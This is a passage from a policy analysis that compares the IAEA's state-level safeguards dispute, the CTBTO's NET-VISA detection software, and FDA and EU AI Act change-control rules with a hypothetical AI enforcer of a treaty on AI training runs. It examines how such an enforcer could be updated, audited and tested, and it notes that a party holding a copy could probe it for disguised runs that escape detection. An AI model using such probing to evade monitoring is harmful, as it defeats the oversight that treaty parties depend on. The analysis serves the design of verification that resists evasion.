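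The states involved in the Überlingen investigation disagreed about who was to blame, and the appendices to the German report contain three formal dissents. Russia stressed the controller's misleading information and argued that the Boeing's crew could have avoided the collision. Switzerland, whose company had employed the controller, wanted the report to list the Tupolev's descent below its assigned altitude as a further cause. Bahrain, where the Boeing's operator was based, wanted more emphasis on failings at the Swiss company.

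None of the dissents defended the old reversal logic. Every state wanted fewer collisions, and all could accept the same measure of success, because the distance between two aircraft does not depend on whose they are. Having to pay for the upgrade gave airlines a reason to delay, but no country gained an advantage over another from the fault. In the enforcer treaty, however, Party A benefits when its split training runs go undetected. This gives it an incentive to dispute the test cases, the correct answers and the need for any repair, and the engineers' methods would not remove that incentive.

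## The dispute over how the IAEA judges states

Governments agree more easily on how to keep aircraft apart than on how inspectors should judge them, because each may suspect that its rivals shaped the inspection method. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has faced that suspicion since 2012. Without amending its agreements with states, it changed how it checks that they keep nuclear material out of weapons. Russia objected, and in 2026 it still called the new method an experiment.

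The IAEA's staff, known as the Secretariat, reach a conclusion about every inspected state each year. Governments respond through the Board of Governors, whose 35 member states can refer a case to the UN Security Council, and through a yearly General Conference of all members. The Secretariat's work resembles that of an AI enforcer, except that diplomats decide the consequences.

### From facilities to whole states

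The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, requires member states without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA safeguards. These are inspections and accounting checks meant to reveal whether a state has diverted nuclear material to weapons. Each state signs its own safeguards agreement with the IAEA, and most of these agreements follow a model from the early 1970s.

For two decades, inspectors concentrated on the facilities that states had declared. In 1991 they began to use the Safeguards Criteria, checklists that set how often and how closely to inspect each type of facility. The IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014) lists how quickly inspectors aimed to detect a diversion: within one month for separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium, three months for such material in spent fuel, and a year for material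 that needs enrichment or irradiation before it can be used in a bomb. The checklists assumed that any state might know how to build a bomb, so reactors of the same type received the same inspections in every country.

Inspectors using checklists for declared facilities could not find what a state had left out. In 1991 inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme. *A Lexical History of the State-Level Concept and Issues for Today* (Mayhew, 2021) cites an estimate that Iraq could have produced a bomb by autumn 1993. In 1992 the Board confirmed that the existing agreements also cover undeclared material, much as parties to a treaty can settle its meaning by agreeing on an interpretation. Inspectors still lacked the right to visit many places, so in 1997 the Board approved a model Additional Protocol with wider access, which each state is free to sign or refuse.

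If the Secretariat finds no sign of diverted or undeclared material in a state that has the Protocol in force, it draws the "broader conclusion" that all the state's nuclear material is in peaceful use. In 2001 the Secretariat began to write individual inspection plans for states with this status. In its report for 2004, it called this approach the **state-level concept** and said it would extend it to other states.

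### What the method changes

To begin a state-level plan, a team of Secretariat staff looks for every technically plausible route by which the state could get enough material for a bomb, which for plutonium means 8 kilograms. A route counts as plausible if the state could complete it within five years, according to *The Future of IAEA Safeguards* (2020), a collection of papers by mostly Russian and American experts. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, ran the project that produced it with a research centre in Moscow.

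In one of the collection's examples, a state has a uranium conversion plant and a research reactor. It could divert uranium from the plant, make it into targets at a secret workshop, irradiate them in the reactor to create plutonium, and extract the plutonium at another secret site. The team aims to detect each step and chooses measures to do so, such as inspecting the reactor, taking environmental samples at research institutes, or reading the state's scientific publications.

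Six factors about the state influence the plan:

- its type of safeguards agreement and the Secretariat's latest conclusion about it;
- its nuclear industry and technical abilities;
- the quality of its national system for tracking nuclear material;
- the inspection methods that the Agency can use there, such as remote monitoring;
- its cooperation with the Agency;
- the Agency's past experience in the country.

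The effect on inspections depends on the state's status. In states where the Secretariat has drawn the broader conclusion, inspectors need not pursue every goal every year, and the IAEA's *The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards Implementation at the State Level* (2013) predicted less fieldwork than before. In other states, the old checklists still determine most inspections at declared facilities. The team also evaluates everything the Agency knows about a state, including information from public sources and other governments. Most of this information still comes from the inspected states and the Agency's own work; accounting reports alone contain about 700,000 entries a year.

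The Secretariat defends this as a better use of limited resources. In the five years before 2014, the amount of nuclear material under safeguards grew by 14 per cent without a matching increase in resources. Under the agreements, the Agency is meant to concentrate on material that a state could readily turn into weapons, and to keep routine inspections to the minimum that works.

The change did affect states unequally, since those that had signed the Protocol gained most. But an unequal effect can have a good reason, as the extra findings against Party A did in the worked example. A secret programme is harder to hide in a state that gives inspectors wider access, so fewer routine visits may be enough there.

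### The quarrel of 2012 to 2014

No state seriously challenged the state-level concept until the Board met in June 2012, when several said they did not know what it was or where the Agency was using it. Russia accused the Secretariat of making decisions "behind closed doors". Mayhew attributes the dispute partly to poor communication. The concept had appeared in official reports for years, but a 2010 speech by the head of safeguards made it sound new. A 2012 report to the Board then described the six factors and the evaluation teams in some detail. Many delegations had been too small to study the earlier reports. The Secretariat's changing vocabulary made things worse. At one Board meeting, a senior official said the state-level concept differed from "integrated safeguards", and another said they were the same.

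The General Conference asked for an explanation, and the Director General, Yukiya Amano, provided the 2013 paper. He asked the Board only to "take note" of it. Rockwood, a former IAEA lawyer, describes the response to the paper as "decidedly vitriolic" and reports that some states used the occasion to question measures in place since the early 1990s.

The Secretariat then collected written questions from governments and held six technical meetings between January and July 2014. In the longer paper that followed, the IAEA assured states that the method would create no new rights or obligations and would not reinterpret existing ones. It also said that the list of six factors was complete and excluded political considerations, that states with the same type of agreement would go through the same procedures, and that it would consult a state before changing inspections on its territory. According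 to Mayhew, even some vocal critics received this paper well. The General Conference wrote the assurance about rights and obligations into its 2014 resolution, and in 2015 it called for strict adherence to the existing agreements.

### Who had to approve the change

Even after the consultations, Russia maintained its procedural objection that the Board should approve the concept. The Secretariat replied that the Board had approved the Additional Protocol because the protocol went beyond the Agency's existing powers, whereas deciding how to use those powers was the Secretariat's own job. It could also cite the precedent of 2002, when the Board had only taken note of its plans for integrated safeguards.

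The United States, Australia, Canada and the European Union defended the method at the Board in September 2012. Hibbs (2012) thought in *Russia's Safeguards Problem* that only Russia then wanted the Board to decide the future of safeguards.

The Secretariat seems to have the better legal argument, because no state has to give inspectors access that its agreement allowed it to refuse. But an inspectorate that can choose among thousands of lawful inspections could comply with every agreement and still examine one country much more closely than another for no good reason. An AI enforcer could do the same after retraining.

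### Secret information from rival governments

In October 2014 Russia's governor on the Board, Grigory Berdennikov, complained that the Secretariat expected states to "simply trust" its choice of information. He feared that the Agency would become a supranational body for analysing intelligence. Russia had reasons for concern, because in 2011 the Board had found Syria in breach of its agreement, largely on the basis of American intelligence and despite Russia's opposition.

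Tariq Rauf, a former head of verification policy coordination at the IAEA, described the difficulty to Gevorgyan (2026), in *IAEA Safeguards Under Pressure*. A government reports that another state is buying nuclear equipment on the black market but forbids the Agency to show the evidence to the accused state. The accused must then answer the charge without knowing who made it or what evidence supports it.

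The Agency says it treats such information as a reason to ask questions and look further. Amano said in 2019 that information from other governments was a very small part of what the Agency used and that "we do not take any information at face value". An allegation must also concern a place that inspectors can visit. Mayhew adds that the Agency quickly recognised that some of the information the United States used to justify invading Iraq was inauthentic.

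A case from Iran shows how the IAEA can act on a tip from a state's adversary but base its finding on its own samples. Israeli agents stole an archive of nuclear documents in Tehran in 2018, and the IAEA used information from it to request access to a site in the suburbs. *Iran on the Boil in the IAEA Boardroom* (Hibbs, 2020) recounts that inspectors took six environmental samples there in February 2019 and that laboratories found particles of processed uranium. Iran had declared neither the material nor the site.

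Russia has also supplied such information when it suited its interests. *IAEA Safeguards Development and Russia's National Interest* (Hibbs, 2014) cites Russia's disclosures about South Africa's weapons work in the early 1990s and information it provided in 2002 that helped the Agency doubt American claims about Iraq.

Checking each tip protects states against false accusations, but it does not ensure that inspectors look equally hard at every state. Suppose Parties A and B each hide ten illegal sites, and only A has an enemy with good spies. Inspectors check the tips they receive and find six of A's sites but only two of B's. Every finding is correct, yet inspectors miss 40 per cent of A's violations and 80 per cent of B's. Ignoring the tips would make these rates more equal only by letting A hide more. The parties to an AI enforcer would face the same choice if they let it use reports from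 governments. Retraining it to give those reports more weight would favour states whose rivals have weak intelligence services.

### Biased, or impossible to check

Critics also worried about the six factors, three of which seemed open to subjective judgment. Some developing countries feared that the Agency would penalise them for having less advanced systems for tracking nuclear material. Others asked how anyone could measure "cooperation" or "experience". The Secretariat answered that it would look at such things as late reports, delays in granting access and refused visas. Mayhew considers cooperation measurable on this basis but concedes that experience is more qualitative.

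None of this shows that the method is biased. According to Hibbs, Russia complained of a double standard because the IAEA had treated Iran severely but made no finding of non-compliance against South Korea for enriching uranium without reporting it. Some Western experts agreed in principle, though many pointed to Iran's much longer record of deception. But the decision on South Korea did not depend on the state-level concept.

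The critics had a stronger case when they said they could not tell whether the method was fair. NTI's experts reported in 2020 that the plans were internal documents that even the state concerned could not read. The Agency had yet to set performance targets for the plans, and nobody outside the Secretariat had assessed how well they worked. The list of plausible routes depended on each team's judgment of how quickly a state could acquire a missing skill. Member states could not tell from the annual report whether the conclusions about each country were sound.

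The old checklists were cruder but easier to check. The Secretariat had given them to governments in 1991, so a diplomat could compare the number of inspections at two similar reactors with the number required. Under the state-level concept, inspectors may visit one reactor more often because only its country has a reprocessing plant, or because a team distrusts its government, and outsiders cannot tell which reason applies.

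If the Secretariat's method were biased, for example by giving too much weight to late paperwork, the Secretariat could correct it. But if the method is already fair and the Secretariat cannot demonstrate this, changing it will not help. Someone the critics trust has to examine how the method works, and until that happens the Secretariat can lose as much trust as it would if it were biased.

A government can exploit this uncertainty, because no evidence could fully rule out bias. Most of the people Hibbs questioned in 2012 thought Russia's objections were really about its relations with the United States. The method also changes little for Russia, which, as a nuclear-weapon state, voluntarily offers some facilities for inspection. Still, a politically motivated objection can be valid, and the American experts in the NTI project shared several of these concerns.

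The statistical tests in the worked example would not settle the dispute for the IAEA. Hibbs's 2014 list of countries with undisclosed nuclear activities since the 1990s has only six entries, far too few to estimate error rates for each state. The Agency could give several teams the same invented country and see whether they wrote similar plans, but experienced staff might guess which real country it resembled. An AI enforcer would be much easier to test this way, because a reset model would retain nothing from earlier versions of the same case.

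### An "experiment" that covers most states

The Secretariat kept extending the method. It had plans for 53 states in 2014, and by the end of 2019 it had them for 132 of the 183 states with safeguards agreements in force. One of the 132 was a nuclear-weapon state. The other 131 held 97 per cent of the safeguarded nuclear material in states with comprehensive agreements, which cover all of a state's peaceful nuclear activities.

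In 2018, a third report to the Board reviewed the experience so far. Officials later listed lessons that resembled the critics' concerns, including the need for more consistent evaluation teams and stronger internal controls against discrimination. In 2019 the Agency began a two-year project to standardise the analysis of routes to a bomb and to develop performance targets.

These improvements did not change Russia's position. Russia's representative, Mikhail Kondratenkov, told a preparatory meeting in 2025 that Russia still expected a comprehensive report for the Board's "consideration and approval" (*Statement by the Representative of the Russian Federation Mr. Mikhail Kondratenkov*). At the Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference in 2026, he called state-level approaches "merely an experiment" by the Secretariat and interested states until the Board receives such a report to decide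 on (*Statement by Mr. Mikhail Kondratenkov*). He similarly said that Russia regards the test-ban treaty's monitoring system as still in test mode. He also said that the IAEA may rely only on information whose credibility the Secretariat will defend in open debate.

Russia calls the method an "experiment," a word that does not fit a method covering nearly all the relevant material. The label does not stop any inspections, but it gives a state that dislikes a finding a way to reject the method that produced it. This matters more when a finding could have severe consequences. In 2025, an attack on Iran came less than two weeks after an IAEA report. Rauf told Gevorgyan that observers may assume the report led to the attack, a conclusion Rauf rejects.

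In 2026, Rauf partly answered Russia by saying that the Secretariat develops its methods in consultation with member states and has autonomy only in applying them. He also thought that the current Director General, Rafael Grossi, had restored the Agency's reputation for technical independence, although the Iranian case remained highly political.

### What might have settled it

Earlier disclosure would have prevented much of the confusion. At the 2014 meetings, the Secretariat answered many questions it could have answered in 2010, and the reception improved as a result. Governments needed a chance to ask questions, and a paragraph in a long technical report had not been enough. But Berdennikov made his complaint about trust two months after the 2014 paper appeared, so explanation alone did not satisfy Russia.

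Publishing the complete list of factors also kept the Secretariat from quietly adding a political one. States still did not know how much each factor counted. Publishing the full plans would reveal this, but it would also show a state which routes to a bomb inspectors were least likely to check that year. Some of NTI's experts suggested appointing a "safeguards auditor", who could compare plans for different countries and report whether the differences had technical reasons, without publishing the details. States would then have a narrower dispute, over whom to appoint.

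A Board vote would have answered the procedural objection directly, and the Board might well have approved the method, since so many Western states supported it. But the Secretariat had reasons to avoid a vote: asking for approval would have implied that it needed approval, and the states that were reopening measures from the 1990s could have demanded concessions on those too. A vote also would not have shown that the method was fair. An AI enforcer treaty that specified from the start which updates need a vote would at least avoid the dispute over procedure.

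The objection to using secret intelligence is the hardest to meet. Berdennikov moved some way towards a compromise in 2020, when he and three other experts in the NTI project, two of them former American or Australian officials, proposed common principles. They accepted that the Secretariat should evaluate all relevant information, provided that it described the basis of its conclusions to the Board and defended it in open discussion. The Secretariat can do this with its own samples and measurements, but not with a document that a government supplied on condition of secrecy. Neither an auditor nor a Board vote would oblige that government to release the document.

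## New detection software for the nuclear test ban

The organisation that monitors for nuclear tests avoids much of the IAEA's trouble with secret evidence because it sends its raw measurements to every state that signed the test-ban treaty. It has also prepared to replace the program that turns those measurements into a list of events. The new program, NET-VISA, uses machine learning. The organisation ran it alongside the old one for eight years before the signatory states accepted it in 2025.

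The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in 1996, and 187 states have signed it. It takes effect only when all 44 states named in it have ratified it, and some, including the United States, have not. Until then, a Preparatory Commission of the signatories runs the monitoring system. According to the CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), the Commission had certified 293 of the 321 planned stations by the end of 2025. Most stations record vibrations in the ground, sound in the oceans or very low-frequency sound in the air, and the rest sample the air for radioactive material.

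### From vibrations to a list of events

The stations send their data to the International Data Centre in Vienna, where software first examines each station's data separately. It compares the strength of the latest signal with a longer average. If the signal is strong enough, the software records a detection, with the signal's time and strength and the direction it came from. Arora, Russell and Sudderth report in *NET-VISA*, their 2013 paper on the new program, that as many as 90 per cent of these detections are false.

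A second program then decides which detections at different stations came from the same event. This is hard because an earthquake sends out several kinds of wave, which travel at different speeds and reach each station at different times. Global Association, a program from the 1990s, has done this since the system's early years. It produces three automatic lists, the last about six hours after the stations record the data. Analysts review that last list and produce their bulletin by deleting false events, correcting locations and adding events the program missed.

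The analysts have a lot to correct. Arora and colleagues found that the automatic system missed nearly a third of the events in the relevant size range, and that about half the events it listed were not real.

### How NET-VISA chooses an explanation

NET-VISA replaces only the second program. It looks for the set of events that best explains all the detections, using Bayes' rule:

P(events | detections) ∝ P(events) × P(detections | events)

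The left side is the probability of a set of events given what the stations recorded. The first term on the right is how probable those events were beforehand, based on the location, frequency and size of past events. The second is the probability that such events would have produced these detections and left the other stations silent. Older methods usually ignore silent stations, but NET-VISA counts them as evidence because a large explosion near a sensitive station should have registered there.

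There are far too many combinations to check, so the program starts with a guess and improves it:

1. For each detection, it works out where and when an event could have caused it.
2. It tries locations around that point and keeps the one that best fits the detections at all stations.
3. It moves detections to whichever event explains them best, then tries 100 small random changes to each event's place, time, depth and size. It repeats this step many times.
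4. It deletes any event that is less probable than the alternative explanation, that the detections were noise or the tail of an earlier signal.

The program learns from past bulletins how each station behaves, such as how often it detects an event of a given size. At first it relearned this every week, and experts worried that an error in the weekly training could disrupt operations. Shashkin, Khukhuudei and colleagues instead trained it on about ten years of data, as described in *Software Engineering Aspects of Modifying and Enhancing NET-VISA*. In a test covering eight weeks, it found 78 per cent of the analysts' events, up from 77 per cent, and a combined measure of missed and false events improved slightly.

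The change improved accuracy only slightly, but it also gives states a stable version to examine. An AI enforcer that retrained itself every week would need new sealed test cases every week, and the parties could hardly produce them that fast.

### From a workshop in 2009 to approval in 2025

The project began with a workshop for machine-learning researchers in March 2009. *The machine-learning tool NET-VISA from cradle to adulthood* (Le Bras, Arora and colleagues, 2019) reports that analysts tried an early version in 2013 and 2014, and that from 2015 to 2017 the developers tested the program offline on a full year of old data. Experts from signatory states took part in the offline tests, according to the summary of the same talk (Le Bras, 2019).

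In July 2017, NET-VISA began producing its own daily list of events from live data. Analysts examined the list but kept its events out of the official bulletin. From January 2018 they used it systematically, but only after reviewing the old program's list, and they saw only the events the old program had missed. NET-VISA could therefore add candidates for human review but not remove any, so a fault in it would have wasted the analysts' time without hiding an explosion the old program had found. After the change, the analysts' bulletin grew by about 4.6 per cent, or seven events a day.

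Parties replacing an AI enforcer could copy this arrangement. During a trial period, the new version could only refer additional cases to human inspectors, and the old version's findings would stand. This would suit an update meant to catch violations the old version missed, such as Party A's split training runs, but it would not help a weather centre that the old version wrongly accused, because the new version could not clear it.

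Running the programs in parallel also left part of the replacement untested. The centre receives data continuously from its primary stations but requests data from the auxiliary ones only when an early automatic list suggests they may have recorded something. The old program produced that list, so it helped select the data that NET-VISA analysed. Replacing an AI enforcer that chooses which records to request would raise the same problem. The new version might request different records, and replaying old cases would not show what it would have done with them.

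In 2019 Le Bras and colleagues named full replacement as the next step, which meant testing NET-VISA on the whole chain of three lists. Miljanovic Tamarit, Arora and colleagues were still reporting on tests of that chain in June 2023, in *Status of NET-VISA Toward the Operational use for Nuclear Explosion Monitoring*. Le Bras had written that NET-VISA would take over "if sufficient confidence is established". That condition has no numerical threshold, unlike the paired test in the worked example, which has an agreed margin.

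Working Group B, a technical body, made the decision in 2025. It brings together all the signatories, according to NORSAR, a Norwegian seismological institute. The group's waveform experts reviewed six presentations and proposed that analysts start from the list produced by the version of NET-VISA trained on long-term data, and the group agreed. CTBTO's annual report records the approval but gives no date for the switch.

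### What 292 known events show

Arora and colleagues report that the data centre tested NET-VISA over three months in 2012 by counting how many of the events in the analysts' bulletin it found. The test used a stricter version of the bulletin that contains only events detected by at least three primary stations. NET-VISA found 86 per cent of the 7,898 events, and the old program found 75 per cent. About half of the events on each program's list had no match in the bulletin.

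But NET-VISA learns from the analysts' work, so it can score well on this test by repeating their habits. The analysts had also started from the old program's list, which influenced what they found. To avoid both problems, Le Bras and colleagues used 292 events from 2013 that the International Seismological Centre, which collects earthquake data from around the world, had confirmed independently.

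| List | Known events matched | Average location error |
|---|---|---|
| NET-VISA | 135 (46%) | 98 km |
| Old program | 99 (34%) | 81 km |
| Analysts' bulletin | 126 (43%) | 21 km |

NET-VISA matched 36 more events than the old program and nine more than the analysts. The matching rule was loose, allowing a difference of two minutes and five degrees of latitude and longitude, and five degrees of latitude is more than 500 kilometres. Luck probably explains little of the difference between the programs, although a program that lists more events will get more matches by chance. NET-VISA's list for the year was only 15 per cent longer than the old program's, but it matched 36 per cent more of the known events.

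The new program was worse than the old one at locating events. Even for the 93 events on all three lists, its average error was 90 kilometres, compared with 75 for the old program and 19 for the analysts. An error that large can place an explosion in the wrong country, so the automatic list alone is not enough evidence to accuse a state.

The comparison also doesn't count false events. A program that reported an explosion everywhere at every minute would match all 292 known events. The known events are unlike a secret nuclear test, because they had enough instruments nearby to be located very precisely and nobody was trying to hide them. All three lists missed 144 of them, which reflects the network's limits but doesn't show which country benefits from those limits.

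### Does an event in a quiet region need stronger evidence?

NET-VISA rates an event as more likely in places where events have happened before. The 2013 version based 99.9 per cent of the probability it gave to locations on past events and spread the remaining 0.1 per cent evenly over the Earth so that it could still recognise an explosion anywhere. A state with few earthquakes might therefore have a better chance of hiding a small test.

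Arora and colleagues give an example of how large the effect can be. In March 2009, one station in New Zealand and two in Australia detected a weak event northeast of New Zealand. NET-VISA gave it a score of 16.0. The score is the natural logarithm of how much more probable a real event is than noise, and the program deletes any event that scores below zero. The old program had placed the event further west, in a quieter area where NET-VISA's location term is 7.3 lower, so NET-VISA assigns an event there a probability about 1,500 times lower before it uses the evidence.

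With equally good evidence in the quieter area, the event would have scored 8.7 and stayed on the list. An event that scored 5 near New Zealand would have scored −2.3 there, and the program would have deleted it. So an event in a quiet region needs slightly stronger evidence. Each of the three detections added between 8.8 and 14.8 points, so one more like them would have made up for the location.

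The location of a large explosion hardly affects its score. When the developers ran NET-VISA on the data from 2013, North Korea's nuclear test that February scored 821.5, and its location had lowered the score by only 12.7 points. A state could benefit only if its test was small enough for very few stations to detect it, but a state that wanted to cheat would choose that kind of test.

*The Effects of Uniform Prior and Event Definition Criteria* (Arora, Arora and colleagues, 2023) tested the effect directly by making every location equally likely. The program then found more of the events in the analysts' bulletins, which suggests that the usual setting suppresses some real ones. It also produced "very many spurious events". Analysts can review only so many candidates a day, so the developers had a good reason to keep the unequal setting. The results were worldwide totals, so they do not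 show how many of the recovered events were in quiet regions.

In *Signal-based Bayesian Seismic Monitoring*, Moore and Russell (2017) collected 24 events from such regions in the western United States, each with no recorded predecessor within 50 kilometres. The old program found six. SIGVISA, an experimental successor to NET-VISA that analyses the raw vibrations, also found six when set to produce the same share of false events. It did at least as well as NET-VISA. Twenty-four events in one well-studied region are too few to rule out a disadvantage elsewhere. In 2019 Le Bras and colleagues planned a more demanding test with artificial data, including an explosion where the network is least sensitive and another hidden among an earthquake's aftershocks.

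Arora improved the map of past events with the International Seismological Centre's extensive catalogue, which made the predicted locations more accurate. But such a catalogue depends on where countries have installed instruments, so a poorly monitored region could look quieter than it is.

Differences between countries can also have causes unrelated to the map. Arora and colleagues compared one week of NET-VISA's results with the records of denser local networks:

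| Region | Events in local records | Found by analysts | Found by NET-VISA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 1,565 | 1.9% | 2.2% |
| Mainland United States | 132 | 3.0% | 14.4% |
| Italy | 96 | 1.0% | 2.1% |
| Kazakhstan | 65 | 16.9% | 29.2% |

The local networks in this table do not all record events down to the same size, and a long list of tiny tremors makes any global system look poor. A fair comparison would use events of equal size and account for how far away the stations are. Without those adjustments, a suspicious diplomat could use the table to argue that the new software monitors the United States much more closely than before, with almost no change for Japan.

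From July 2018 to September 2019, NET-VISA listed more than twice as many events in the eastern Mediterranean as the old program did, compared with 16 per cent more worldwide. The most likely reason is an auxiliary station on Crete. The old program did not let auxiliary stations start a new event, whereas NET-VISA treats all stations alike. This was a reasonable technical choice, but it increased scrutiny of one region without anyone having decided that the region deserved it.

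An AI enforcer trained on past verdicts would probably learn a similar map, but of states instead of places. It would need less evidence against a party with many confirmed violations than against one with a clean record. This might reduce total errors, but two parties that submitted identical evidence could receive different verdicts. The treaty would have to specify whether a party's past violations may count against it, because engineers should not settle that question by choosing the training data.

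### States' own copies of the data and software

If NET-VISA does treat regions unequally, states have ways to find out. CTBTO's network sends raw and processed data to the signatories, about 36 gigabytes a day in total. The organisation also distributes a software package, NDC in a Box, that lets a country's national data centre analyse the recordings itself. Le Bras and colleagues mention a version of NET-VISA for this package. A government that distrusts the official list can rerun the program, change the map of likely locations or use a different program.

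The most important safeguard is that each government decides for itself whether a nuclear test has taken place. Analysts review the list, and the organisation then gives the data and the bulletins to states "for their assessment". An error in NET-VISA can still mislead governments or waste their time.

Not every state can make use of these rights. Since 2022, CTBTO has helped 17 signatories set up or revive a national data centre and has delivered equipment to 19. NET-VISA can normally keep up on a computer with six processor cores, but its developers needed 160 after the Japanese earthquake of March 2011. Finding a subtle bias would also take seismologists, and some governments have few of them. States without that expertise must rely on others to check the software, although with 187 signatories there is a good chance that at least one rival will check it.

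An AI enforcer could offer its parties less openness than the test ban does. Vibrations from an explosion cross borders, and a state loses little by letting others see them. Electricity records and chip inventories, however, would reveal what Party A's companies and laboratories are doing, so A would not want B to have them. The parties could still share the model and a set of invented cases. Each could then check whether the model had shifted in favor of one side, without seeing the other's real records.

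A party with a copy of the enforcer could try different ways of disguising a training run until it found one that the model missed. A state could use NET-VISA in the same way to plan an explosion among aftershocks, but it would still have to get past the analysts and every other government's experts. If the enforcer's verdict triggered penalties automatically, there would be no human review to catch what the model missed. Instead of handing out copies, the parties could let their experts test the model at a shared site, with a limit on the number of trials.

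### Russia and the monitoring system's "test mode"

In 2026, Russia's representative, Kondratenkov, called the IAEA's state-level concept an experiment. He also said of the International Monitoring System, the test ban's network of stations, that "any changes to its configuration are not possible" until the treaty enters into force. He was not talking about the data centre's software. He said that Russia fully supports the Preparatory Commission's work and had completed its own part of the network, the second largest in the world, in 2023.

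He more likely meant that the number, type and location of the stations must not change than that all equipment must stay as it is. In 2025 CTBTO worked on 62 projects to replace or renovate ageing equipment at certified stations, three of them in Russia. Under this interpretation, Russia's position does not conflict with the approval of NET-VISA.

A government could still stretch the argument to cover software, since a new program can change what the network detects as much as a new station can. The freeze would then last until all 44 states had ratified, so a single state that refused could keep an outdated program in use for decades. The freeze might even delay ratification. Arora and colleagues note that the difficulty of detecting tests was one of the main reasons the US Senate refused to ratify in 1999, and they hope that better monitoring will improve the treaty's chances. An enforcer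 treaty with a trial period could prevent this dispute by stating which parts of the system the parties may update before the treaty takes effect.

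## Approving retraining in advance: medical devices and the EU AI Act

The test-ban signatories took eight years to accept one new program. An AI enforcer might need retraining every few months, and the treaty's parties could not spend years accepting each version. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices before companies may sell them, has the same problem with AI that reads scans or monitors patients. It used to authorise only software that stayed fixed afterwards. Now it can examine a set of planned changes together with the device. The company may then retrain the software without asking again if each new version passes tests agreed beforehand.

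### The FDA's change control plans

The FDA calls this arrangement a **predetermined change control plan**. Congress gave it a legal basis in December 2022 (21 U.S.C. § 360e–4). A company needs no new application for a change that is consistent with an approved plan. The device must already be safe and effective without the planned changes, so a company cannot get a weak product approved by promising to improve it.

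The FDA explained what a plan should contain in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024). The current edition, issued under the same title in August 2025, keeps the same three parts for a plan. It applies to all three of the FDA's main routes to market, as Brown and Szewczyk (2025) explain in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*.

- **The description of modifications** lists the planned changes. The FDA recommends a small number, each specific enough to test. A company might plan to retrain on data from new patients, add the patient's age as an input or support another brand of scanner. It may not change what the device is for.
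- **The modification protocol** covers how the company will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it. The company keeps the test data away from its developers and sets the pass marks in advance. It compares each new version with both the original and the latest one. If a version fails because of the planned change itself, the company records the failure and does not release it.
- **The impact assessment** weighs the benefits and risks of each change by itself, how one change affects another, and the cumulative effect of them all.

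The statute is binding, unlike the guidance. If a company departs from its plan, the device generally becomes legally "adulterated and misbranded", and the FDA can have it seized.

### Which changes stay inside a plan

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is an AI monitor for intensive care that sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The plan allows retraining to reduce false alarms, as long as the monitor's ability to detect real emergencies stays within an agreed margin of the original's. In the example, the company retrains the model, false alarms fall significantly, and detection stays within the margin, so the company can release the new version without asking the FDA.

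In a second scenario, the company discovers that its retrained model can also predict instability before it begins. Doctors would presumably welcome this. But the plan contains no method for testing predictions, so the company needs a new authorisation before it can sell the monitor for that purpose.

In another example, a company makes software that recommends ventilator settings. Its plan allows retraining for a particular group of patients, but when the company retrains the software, it has to depart from the agreed method for establishing the correct answers. Because this breaks the protocol, the company needs a new authorisation even though the plan lists the change. The same rule would suit a treaty enforcer, since a party that could choose new experts to mark the test could influence the result without changing the model.

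In *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026) describe a real update to Fibresolve, which examines chest scans for signs of idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Their affiliations include the manufacturer, IMVARIA. The second version adds a neural network that also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. If any of these is missing, the system uses only the old version.

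Both versions were tested on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease. The new version identified 37 of the 83, up from 34, and wrongly flagged 26 of the other 217, down from 29. Ten patients' results changed, and the totals imply that eight became correct and two became wrong. The improvement could be due to chance, but the plan did not require the new version to be better. It had to meet the same minimum standards as the original, recognising more than 30 per cent of the patients with the disease and clearing more than 80 per cent of the others, and neither measure could fall by more than 10 percentage points. The update met these conditions.

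An enforcer would need a stricter test. If Party A commits 1,000 violations a year, as in the worked example, a 10-point drop in the detection rate would let 100 more go undetected. IMVARIA also reused the patients from its test of the first version. The FDA asks companies how they will prevent bias when they reuse a test, because developers can learn from earlier results. Testing the enforcer on fresh, sealed cases would avoid this bias.

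Such plans are still uncommon. According to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, 28 of the 168 AI devices authorised in 2024 had one, and 15 of those 28 were in radiology. *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models* reports that the FDA had authorised more than 1,247 AI devices in total by mid-2025.

Outsiders have little basis for judging the plans. The FDA recommends publishing a summary of the planned changes and tests, but companies may withhold trade secrets. Of the 168 public summaries from 2024, only 26 reported race or ethnicity, so even before an update, patients often could not tell how well a device had worked for people like them.

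The experience so far also comes mainly from AI that does one narrow task. An enforcer would probably run on a language model. In August 2026, the FDA (2026) was still asking for views on how to evaluate and monitor devices that use generative AI.

### Planned changes under the EU AI Act

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 applies a similar idea to "high-risk" AI, such as systems that screen job applicants. Before selling such a system, the provider must show that it meets the Act's requirements, a step called conformity assessment. The provider must repeat the assessment after a **substantial modification**. Article 3(23) defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. Under Article 43(4), if a system keeps learning in use, changes that the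 provider decided on in advance and described in the technical documentation do not count as substantial modifications.

Under this definition, a planned change is not a substantial modification, however large it is, so the protection depends on how strict the initial review of the plan was. In the United States, a government agency does this review. Under the AI Act, providers do it themselves for most of the uses it lists as high-risk, so a company can approve its own planned changes. An enforcer treaty could not give that power to whoever runs the enforcer.

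The Act originally applied these duties from August 2026 for the listed uses and from August 2027 for AI in products such as medical devices. The revision the European Commission proposed in November 2025 postpones these dates to December 2027 and August 2028. Europe therefore has no experience yet of how well the exception works.

### A change plan for an enforcer

One hypothetical design combines the FDA's approach with the tests from the worked example. The parties would ratify a change plan with the treaty. The plan would list the kinds of update engineers may make, the tests each update must pass, and how much an update may change the rates of false accusations and missed violations for each party. Updates that fit the plan would take effect after a notice period, and any others would need a vote or an amendment.

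| Proposed change | Route | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining on new examples of split training runs | Plan | The treaty already bans these runs, and the plan lists this kind of retraining |
| Reading data from a new brand of electricity meter | Plan | The enforcer already uses meter readings |
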